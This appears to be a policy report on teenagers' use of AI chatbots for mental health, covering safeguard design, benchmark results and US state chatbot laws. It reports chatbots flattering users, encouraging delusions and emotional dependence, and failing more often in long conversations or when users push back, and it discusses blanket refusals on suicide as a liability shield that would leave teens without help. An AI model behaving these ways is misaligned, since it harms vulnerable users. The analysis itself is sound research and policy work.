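The alternatives available to young people matter a great deal. McBain and colleagues cite figures showing that 18% of American adolescents had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. By those figures, about 7% of all adolescents, or one in 14, had a major depressive episode and received no care. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be a friend, a search engine or no help at all.

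### Whether the law should act before proof

One argument for acting now is that a mistaken safeguard can be repealed, but some harms, such as a death, can't be undone. Proof will also come late, because a study that follows teenagers for a year will often report on a model that its maker has already replaced. Meanwhile, the companies hold the chat logs, choose the design and earn the revenue, so waiting for outsiders to prove harm rewards them for keeping their data private. The Youth AI Safety Institute would put the burden on the company, and its assessment asks OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe experience. Shi and colleagues want legal intervention before incidental support becomes lasting dependence, and they want it to cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

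The opposing case is that restrictions could also harm young people. Ambrose warns that bans, age checks for all users and broad content restrictions would cut children off from useful tools. A company facing heavy penalties for a wrong word about suicide can easily protect itself by making its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject. A girl who had confided only in the chatbot would then have nowhere to talk about it, and no survey or lawsuit would record what happened to her. The harm to her could also be irreversible, so the fact that death is permanent doesn't settle which policy is more cautious.

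Both arguments are much stronger against some rules than others. The case for requiring chatbots to recognise suicidal messages and offer crisis help doesn't depend on chatbots causing distress, because a suicidal teenager who is already talking to one would benefit from a good response whatever the cause. Nagata and colleagues recommend mandatory crisis detection and referral despite finding no proof of causation, and Ambrose also wants lawmakers to address children's conversations about suicide. Justifying a ban for all minors would require evidence of net harm to minors, which nobody has. Time limits fall in between because they rest largely on the link between heavy use and poor outcomes, and the OpenAI and MIT trial did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot.

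### Studies that could decide it

Researchers could test a protection in a randomised trial, though no ethics board would let them assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. With consent from teenagers and parents, a company could give one group its ordinary teen product and another a version that is less friendly or regularly suggests talking to a person. A third group could keep a diary, to separate the chatbot's effect from that of daily reflection. The researchers would track mood, friendships and help-seeking for a year, and measure usage from the company's logs instead of relying on participants' memory. About 4,000 participants per group would be enough to detect an effect of the size the French team planned for.

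Trials would need far more participants to detect severe harm. Suppose 1% of teenagers go to hospital for self-harm each year, and some design feature raises this to 1.2%. A trial would need roughly 43,000 teenagers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and only a large chatbot company could recruit that many. Suicide is even rarer, so to study it, researchers would need families' permission to compare the chat logs of teenagers who died by suicide with those of similar teenagers who did not.

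*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares Reddit users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned using a companion chatbot with similar people who didn't use one. This design removes fixed differences between the groups, but a person may start using a companion just as their life is getting worse. Studying state chatbot laws could avoid this problem, because teenagers don't choose when the laws take effect. If enough states start enforcing such laws at different times, researchers could compare hospital records across those states and estimate whether the laws themselves reduce self-harm.

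## Can a chatbot be made safe without retraining the model?

A company can make a chatbot much safer without retraining the model, though nobody has yet made one reliably safe by any method. In tests, written instructions and outside monitoring have cut some kinds of bad reply by more than half. But instructions alone made no measurable difference when a teenager only hinted at suicide.

### One message, step by step

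Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells ChatGPT that everyone would be better off without him. He doesn't mention suicide, but *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists feeling like a burden among the warning signs that clinicians know.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically gives the teen version of ChatGPT to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. A separate model estimates the user's age, and OpenAI can replace it without changing the weights of the model that writes the replies. The teen version isn't a new model. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the risk assessment by its Youth AI Safety Institute, describes it as "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features".

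The app then places the boy's message after its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The operator writes these instructions and can rewrite them in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, publishes its system prompts, which include guidance on sensitive conversations.

Next the model drafts a reply, the step at which its training matters most. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy, and they are also trained to refer users to the 988 line. Changing the trained behaviour itself requires changing the model's weights, which only the developer or a firm able to fine-tune the model can do.

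Classifiers can check both a user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. Anthropic uses a classifier to scan conversations for possible suicidal thoughts, and even for fiction about suicide, and displays a banner with helplines when it detects either. Developers have to train these classifiers, but doing so doesn't change the chatbot's own weights.

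After an alarm, the operator may send the conversation to another model or refer the user to crisis resources. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had re-routed sensitive conversations to safer models, which changes which model replies without changing any model's weights. In February 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz summarised Google's policy as redirecting high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. They doubt that a phone number and an abrupt ending are adequate support, because how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself.

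OpenAI may also alert a parent if the family chooses to link accounts, though OpenAI decides when to send an alert. Human review is the weakest safeguard for a boy like this one. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had human reviewers for users who planned to harm others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected a suicidal user directly with a person instead of giving them a number to call. Alerts and human review also work without changing the model's weights.

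### Why most alarms are false

Very few of a chatbot's users are in danger at any time, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. If 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are in danger, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT, that is 1,500 people. A classifier that catches 90% of them finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it raises 9,985 false alarms, and only about 12% of its alarms are real.

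OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. At the same rates, that many users would produce over 11 million alarms a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 23,000 full-time reviewers. Human review is therefore practical only if a much stricter filter first reduces the number of alarms.

However, a filter with a higher threshold misses more people in danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that harmful content sometimes got past its filters, usually because the classifier rated it as less severe than it was. Suppose the company lowered the threshold so that the classifier caught 97% of people in danger but wrongly flagged 3% of everyone else. For every million users, it would find 105 more people but raise almost 20,000 more false alarms. Fewer than 5% of all alarms would be real.

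Adding a second check can work better than changing the alarm threshold. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer outside the model. A small classifier reads each message together with the conversation so far, then a slower reasoning model re-examines the messages it flags to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past crises. If a check like this kept 95% of the real alarms in the first example and removed 90% of the false ones, the remaining alarms would cover about 1,280 people in danger and 1,000 who were not, so more than half would be real.

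The layer's measured accuracy was lower than that. It caught 92% of risky conversations but wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. At that rate, it would raise about 150,000 false alarms per million users, and fewer than 1% of all alarms would be real. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a general chatbot, because the team built its safe conversations from posts about mental health, which are much easier to mistake for a crisis than questions about algebra. On a public set of single prompts, the layer wrongly flagged only 2%.

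How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. A helpline banner briefly annoys the user, so Anthropic can reasonably show one to somebody writing a short story. An alert to a parent reveals something a child said in private, and the parent may be part of the problem. One of the characters Common Sense Media's testers played was a 14-year-old with an abusive father. Even a correct alarm doesn't mean the user is likely to die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

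OpenAI seems to have set a high threshold for parental alerts. The institute's test on new accounts produced none. The company later explained that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay explains only part of the result.

The testers did receive four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks. Before the teen launch, 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant crisis resources produced two alerts. One came three hours after the first such disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, 251 such prompts produced two more, both within the hour. These numbers don't give a hit rate, since OpenAI may send only one alert per subject. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying history. Waiting for a history would reduce false alarms,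 but it would also miss a teenager's first disclosure.

### Guessing a user's age

Teen safeguards don't protect a teenager whom the product treats as an adult. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals behind its estimate of a user's age, such as how old the account is, when it is used and the age the user gave. When unsure, the company applies the safer settings, and adults placed there by mistake can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that users in some countries may need a government ID, and says that age prediction "is not perfect". Neither document gives error rates, so any calculation that needs them has to assume them.

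If 5% of 1,000,000 accounts registered to adults belong to teenagers, the group contains 50,000 teenagers and 950,000 adults. A predictor that catches 80% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would move 40,000 teenagers and 47,500 adults into the teen version, and leave 10,000 teenagers in the adult one. About 46% of the flagged accounts would belong to teenagers. That share is far higher than the crisis classifier's 12%, mainly because teenagers are much more common than users in danger.

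A more cautious predictor might catch 95% of the teenagers but flag 15% of the adults. It would miss only 2,500 teenagers, but 142,500 adults would have to show a face or an ID, or accept a restricted product. Errors also compound between layers. If the age predictor catches 80% of teenagers registered as adults and the crisis classifier catches 90% of those in danger, a safeguard that needs both to work will reach 72% of the endangered teenagers registered as adults, assuming the errors are independent.

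OpenAI's predictor makes both kinds of mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have found themselves in teen mode. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes the opposite mistake. Over a week, the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult-registered accounts. They wrote about puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

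A few test accounts can't establish a miss rate, and a week may be too short for signals that build up over time. But retraining the chatbot would not have fixed this failure, because its replies already reflected the right age. The fault was in the software that sets the account's safeguards.

Anthropic takes a simpler approach and requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. Its classifiers flag anyone who says in conversation that they are younger, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. The drawback is that those teenagers can't use the product at all.

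### What instructions and outside layers achieve

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what a system prompt alone can do. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 scenarios. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of these, the researchers added a system prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17, put safety first, discouraged emotional dependence and called for crisis referrals when a teenager was in immediate danger. Another model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria.

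| Kind of failure | Without the teen prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The rates look high partly because a single failure in any version of a scenario counted as failing the criterion, so the differences between rows matter more. The prompt greatly reduced behaviour it explicitly discouraged, although many replies moved only from failing to partly meeting the standard. It did not improve replies to messages like the boy's, and failures to respond properly to self-harm also stayed close to 75%.

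Many of the chatbots write out some reasoning before they reply, and Mock and colleagues examined it to find out why replies failed. At the start of a conversation, the reasoning almost always mentioned the worrying detail, but in 30% of cases it didn't treat the detail as a risk. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noted the risk but didn't plan everything the situation called for, and 14% when the plan was complete. Cases with a full plan may simply have been easier, but the pattern suggests that a procedure at the right moment would help a chatbot more than another general instruction to be careful.

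The layer that Areias and colleagues built supplies such a procedure. Once it confirms a risk, it gives the model a protocol based on clinical guidelines, covering what to ask and which crisis resources to offer. Five psychologists, who didn't know there were two versions, rated the replies. With the layer, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat. The gap between the models shrank from 35 percentage points to 1, so the layer seems to have made up for most of the difference in their training.

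All but one of the authors work at Sword Health, a digital-care company. They simulated the users, who were not specifically teenagers. The psychologists agreed only moderately on what counted as a proper response. In about a fifth of the risky conversations, the layer flagged the risk two or more turns later than the psychologists would have.

Results from a live product are less encouraging. Fowler reports that, among responses that warranted a crisis resource, the share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after ChatGPT for Teens launched, and the share referring the user to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%. ChatGPT suggested a trusted adult more often, however. Its replies were also about half as long, which may be why some phone numbers disappeared. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not have caused these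 changes.

A small firm that uses another company's model can add most of these layers itself. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a free classifier that applies the operator's own written policy, so the operator can change the rules by editing that policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for the classifier in six areas, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. None specifically covers suicide or self-harm, so an operator worried about the boy's message would have to write that policy itself.

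The firm can also switch to a safer model. Without the teen prompt, failure rates in the SAFE-Teen test ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That 48-point gap is much larger than the average improvement of 18 points from adding the prompt. Even with the prompt, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the time. Switching models may be the most effective step for a firm that does no training itself, but it depends on another company having trained its model well.

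### What training changes

Retraining can produce very large gains. OpenAI's addendum on sensitive conversations compares two versions of GPT-5, seven weeks apart. The share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% in hard test conversations about emotional reliance, and from 27% to 93% in those about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies.

Training is a natural way to reduce flattery because filters have trouble catching it. Each agreeable sentence may be harmless, and the damage comes from hundreds of them in a row. Anthropic reports that its late-2025 models scored 70% to 85% lower on flattery and on encouraging delusions than an earlier model. They did much worse when the company had them continue old conversations that might already have gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference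 to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users can find excessive.

Developers can change a chatbot's tone without retraining it. The teen prompt sharply reduced encouragement of emotional dependence, and the steering vectors in the British trial made a chatbot friendlier or colder without changing its weights. But a system prompt works only on a model trained to follow instructions, and some models follow them much better than others.

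Long conversations are a harder problem. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might offer a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. After an hour, the system prompt is a small part of the text the model is continuing, and the chatbot's earlier replies have become a pattern for it to follow.

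Anthropic's results show that single-message tests can miss failures that appear in longer conversations. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in 86% of longer conversations. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%, so the two models were almost equal on single messages but 30 points apart in longer conversations. The long and short tests used different scenarios and standards, so length doesn't explain the whole drop. Anthropic ran these tests without its system prompt, so the improvement between versions came from the models themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

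Safeguards can also fail more often when users persist. When the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen pushed back against a refusal, the rate at which chatbots gave a mental-health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the teen prompt and by 9.9 points with it. The prompt helped much more when the teenagers turned down outside help. Failures over emotional dependence then rose by 1.6 points with the prompt, compared with 17.6 points without it. In a March 2026 assessment of Claude, however, Common Sense Media (2026) found that crisis resources still appeared when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

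An outside classifier might be less vulnerable to drift because it reads the conversation without taking part in it. Areias and colleagues found no decline in accuracy as conversations grew longer, but only 47 of their conversations had 19 or more turns. That is too few to be conclusive, and a three-hour chat would run far longer than 19 turns.

Training alone can't deal with risk that builds up over several days, because the model's weights hold no record of what a user wrote last week, so the system has to supply one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It also trained ChatGPT to make better use of this context. In hard test cases about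 suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations, and by 50% within single long ones. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so it isn't clear how many failures remain.

### Is different training the only way to comply?

ARI cites state laws that require chatbots to be incapable of encouraging self-harm or suicide, and argues that "the only way to comply is to train the model differently". Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst who considers the House draft's preemption narrow, comes close to the opposite view in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*. He lists ways operators can meet child-safety rules without changing the model, including system prompts, classifiers, output filters, age-aware settings, crisis routing, parental controls and human review.

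They are partly talking about different rules. Chilson's example is an Idaho law that requires operators to make disclosures, adopt a protocol for suicidal thoughts and provide safety measures for minors. He is right about the engineering for duties like these. Operators already use nearly everything on his list, and the results for Qwen suggest that an outside layer can improve the reply itself as well as add a helpline number. Even a ban on encouraging self-harm may not require retraining, because an output filter can block a harmful sentence after the model writes it.

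ARI's claim fails if the law requires a chatbot that can never encourage self-harm, but retraining would not meet that standard either. Nobody can currently promise a zero failure rate. After retraining, OpenAI's model still fell short in 9% of the company's hard suicide-related cases. The best result in SAFE-Teen was a 7.5% failure rate across all criteria, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with the teen prompt.

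ARI has a better case if the standard is that a chatbot should handle hints, flattery and long conversations reasonably well. The teen prompt still left 52% of hints missed, and retraining has produced the largest measured gains in extended conversation. Also, while some tools on Chilson's list, such as an outside classifier, are largely independent of the chatbot's model, others, such as system prompts, depend heavily on how well the developer trained it. An operator with a poorly trained model could adopt the entire list, and its chatbot could still miss the boy's message.

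The evidence therefore favours Chilson on recognising an open crisis and directing the user to help, and a weaker version of ARI's claim on harms that develop slowly. These results can inform, but not answer, the legal question of whether a rule regulates development if companies can best satisfy it by retraining. Any large developer could run a more direct engineering test by comparing four versions of one model (unchanged, retrained, with an outside layer, and with both) in the same hour-long conversations with simulated teenagers.

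## What do state laws require when a chatbot talks to a minor?

Most state chatbot laws require operators to tell users they are talking to AI, refer anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line, and keep sexual content away from minors. Twelve states had such laws by July 2026. That autumn, California and New York went much further, each enacting a long list of things a chatbot may not say or do to a child, including flattery.

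### The common design

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*. Its law took effect on November 5, 2025. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and promptly refer the user to a crisis service, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. They must also regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person. These duties apply to users of all ages, so an operator can comply without learning users' ages.

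California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, has a similar core but adds duties for minors. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, describes SB 243's terms. An operator may not offer a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer a user who "expresses" suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a hotline or text line. A boy who writes that everyone would be better off without him may not meet that condition. In the SAFE-Teen test, chatbots mishandled such hints about half the time.

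If the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Washington's HB 2225 goes further on emotional manipulation. The January proposal would have banned "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026). In *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, the consumer group Public Citizen, which promotes its own model bill, lists eight laws enacted by May 20, 2026. It grades only Washington's law as protecting minors from manipulative features. Georgia's covers some of these features,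 and the other six address only what the group calls extreme harms.

The table compares five of the laws. The start dates come from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and the reminder and crisis rules come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Law | In force | Reminders to adults | Reminders to minors | Crisis protocol covers | Grade from Public Citizen |
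|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | Nov 2025 | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Suicide, self-harm | Extreme harms, all ages |
| California SB 243 | Jan 2026 | No fixed interval | Every 3 hours | Suicide, self-harm | Extreme harms |
| Washington HB 2225 | Jan 2027 | Every 3 hours | Every hour | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders | Manipulative features |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Jan 2027 | No fixed interval | Every 3 hours | Suicide, self-harm | Extreme harms |
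| Nebraska LB 525 | July 2027 | No fixed interval | Every 3 hours | Suicide, self-harm | Extreme harms |

The three-hour reminder will reach very few teenagers, since fewer than 2% of teenage ChatGPT users chat that long without a break, according to OpenAI. The eating-disorder clause probably matters more, because a 14-year-old who says she wants to stop eating would have a much better claim to a referral in Washington or Georgia than in Oregon, where someone would first have to decide that not eating is self-harm.

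The states differ most on when the duties to minors begin. According to MultiState, some states require age assurance first, others apply the rules when an operator knows or should reasonably believe that a user is a minor, and some apply them to all users. SB 243's duties to minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The law also doesn't settle whether information in a chat log counts as the company's knowledge. In one test, ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the tester was 13, but the account stayed in the adult version.

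Another California law has since made it harder for developers to claim they didn't know a user was a minor. It requires apps to request an age-range signal from the phone's operating system or the app store. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a developer who receives the signal legally has "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal.

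Some of the laws also require reporting. Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. A rising count could mean more distressed users or just a more sensitive classifier, so officials won't be able to tell from the count alone whether chatbots are getting safer.

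Private lawsuits may affect companies more than reports do. SB 243 lets an injured person recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Oregon also allows $1,000 per violation, and Orrick lists Washington among the states that let individuals sue. Other states leave enforcement to the attorney general, whose office must staff and fund each case.

### How many states have such a law

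MultiState reported in June 2026 that twelve states had enacted companion-chatbot laws that year, but it listed only eleven. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists the same eleven: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The California and New York laws date from 2025, and the other nine states enacted theirs in 2026.

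Hawaii became the twelfth state with such a law. Its SB 3001 was awaiting the governor's decision in June and was law by July, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Arizona would have been another, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed HB 2311. California and New York enacted new laws in the autumn, but both states were already counted. Bills were still advancing in Michigan and Pennsylvania in May, so the number could be higher by now.

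The count also depends on which laws qualify. According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, New Hampshire's HB 143 forbids online operators, including those of AI chat programs, from communicating with the intent to encourage a child to "imminently engage in" self-harm, suicide, sexual conduct or violence. Including it would bring the count to thirteen, though it isn't specifically a chatbot law. Its intent requirement also makes it an odd fit, since companies rarely intend their chatbots to say such things.

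Far more chatbot bills fail than pass. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year, and Public Citizen's May list shows 38 bills as failed. One of the failed bills, in Minnesota, would have barred minors from chatbots altogether.

### California's three attempts

California legislators passed two competing bills in September 2025 after what Lima-Strong (2025) calls a lobbying blitz in *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which its author had narrowed considerably and which had lost supporters, according to Governing. He vetoed the stricter bill, AB 1064.

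AB 1064 would have prohibited anyone from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. A duty to have a protocol mostly concerns a company's procedures, so a company can comply by adopting sensible ones even if its chatbot sometimes gets a reply wrong. AB 1064 would have barred even a company with good procedures from offering minors a chatbot that could still foreseeably produce a forbidden reply.

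Every current model's replies are partly random, so "capable" sets a very strict standard. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one reply per million and minors send it five million messages a day, it will do so about five times a day, and its maker can foresee this. Read literally, the bill would have kept every general-purpose chatbot away from minors. A court might have read "foreseeably" more narrowly, to cover only failures that ordinary testing would reveal, but a company would have had to risk its business on that reading.

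Newsom took the stricter reading of the bill. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but objected to preparing young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". He promised to work on another bill the next year.

The third attempt began as a ballot measure with a comprehensive set of chatbot rules, which OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, proposed early in 2026. Child-safety and civil-society groups criticised its content and the decision to bypass the legislature, and the two organisations halted it. Legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119 and a parallel bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over its chatbot, therefore helped write the starting point for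 the law that now governs it, although legislators rewrote the bill many times.

SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take measures that reasonably reduce them. An operator that admits children must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and giving praise out of proportion to the context. They also include trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical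 device.

Children's accounts must start with memory of past conversations and push notifications switched off, and with use limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The time limits will affect few users of ChatGPT, where teenagers average under 15 minutes a day, but they could matter a great deal on a companion app.

"Reasonable measures" is a much easier standard to meet than "foreseeably capable". One bad reply doesn't prove a violation, and a family would have to show that the company could reasonably have done more. An earlier version of SB 1119 came closer to AB 1064. According to the official digests collected by CalMatters (2026), it would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, and let families seek punitive damages. Neither provision appears in the digest of the final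 law.

The law's crisis rules also became more flexible. The June draft would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk. Under the final version, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify the linked parent (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm), give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. An operator can therefore choose the crisis line instead of notifying a parent, although *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes parental notice in these cases as a requirement. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed as a result of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

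SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in the duties toward known minors. It deletes SB 243's version of those duties, and the deletion would normally take effect on January 1 of the next year, but the replacement duties don't start until July 1. Between those dates, California may have no three-hour reminder and no chatbot-specific rule on sexual content for minors, though the crisis protocol for all users stays in force.

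Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent failure affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but there is no $1,000 minimum here as there is in SB 243, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Independent audits begin by 2029, but operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps.

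Newsom signed SB 1119 and 12 other child online safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One of the others bars platforms from offering autoplay and personalised feeds to under-16s. DanvilleSanRamon also reports a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted replacing mental-health workers with AI.

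### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's second law, S9051, passed 137–0 in the Assembly and 60–0 in the Senate, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law bans twelve "unsafe" features. Many headlines called it a ban on companion chatbots for children, which is not strictly accurate, though very little of a companion would remain without those features.

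The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids chatbot outputs that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or that encourage a child to keep secrets or avoid professional help. It also forbids a chatbot from suggesting that it has human emotions, stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, or flattering the user. The chatbot may ask about the user's emotions only in direct response to what the user wrote.

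New York's law is closer to AB 1064 than to SB 1119. A feature is unsafe if it produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and the law gives companies no defence for having taken reasonable measures. A company could still argue that one stray sentence isn't a "design feature". If courts reject that argument, New York will have enacted much of what Newsom vetoed, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. But only the attorney general can bring these cases, and she may well ignore isolated violations. She can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could include the model itself.

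Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A kind reply to the girl who wants to stop eating, such as "I'm worried about you", suggests a human emotion and could be an emotional appeal. "How long have you felt this way?" is probably a direct response to her message. But if she changes the subject to homework and the chatbot returns to her feelings ten messages later, the question may be unlawful. The law also forbids claiming a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure, so a tutoring chatbot that calls itself her teacher would likely violate it.

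New York's rule on memory could do real damage. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's mental or physical health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Hochul presented this as privacy protection, and it would stop a companion chatbot from using what a lonely child confided last month to keep the child talking. But OpenAI's safety summaries carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and the rule, taken literally, would forbid them for minors. California's default against memory exempts "information necessary to ensure the child's safety", but New York's rule does not. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, but a regulation probably could not create an exception the statute lacks.

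### Who the definitions leave out

These protections apply only if the chatbot a child uses meets the law's definition. California's SB 243 covers AI systems with human-like responses that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship across conversations. General-purpose chatbots plausibly qualify, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that people often use all-purpose services like ChatGPT as companions, and that many of the new definitions are broad. SB 243 exempts several products. Sidley gives the example of a video-game character that talks only about the game and can't discuss mental health or self-harm.

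New York's S9051 covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This definition clearly includes general-purpose assistants, although Tech Times describes them as outside the law. The exemptions for customer service, research and technical help apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics.

The exemptions are wider elsewhere. According to MultiState, most of the enacted laws exempt systems whose primary purpose isn't companionship, including virtual assistants and AI features embedded in other software. These laws might therefore not cover the general-purpose tools that most young people use when they turn to AI for their mental health.

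Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined how such exemptions spread. In early 2026, legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho introduced bills that closely resembled Oregon's law but favoured companies in new ways. Every bill except Georgia's would have exempted chatbots housed within another service, possibly including Google's and Meta's. The bills also limited lawsuits, and the strictest allowed only the attorney general to sue. The duties to children were narrow as well. Arizona's applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so they would not protect a child who used a chatbot without an account.

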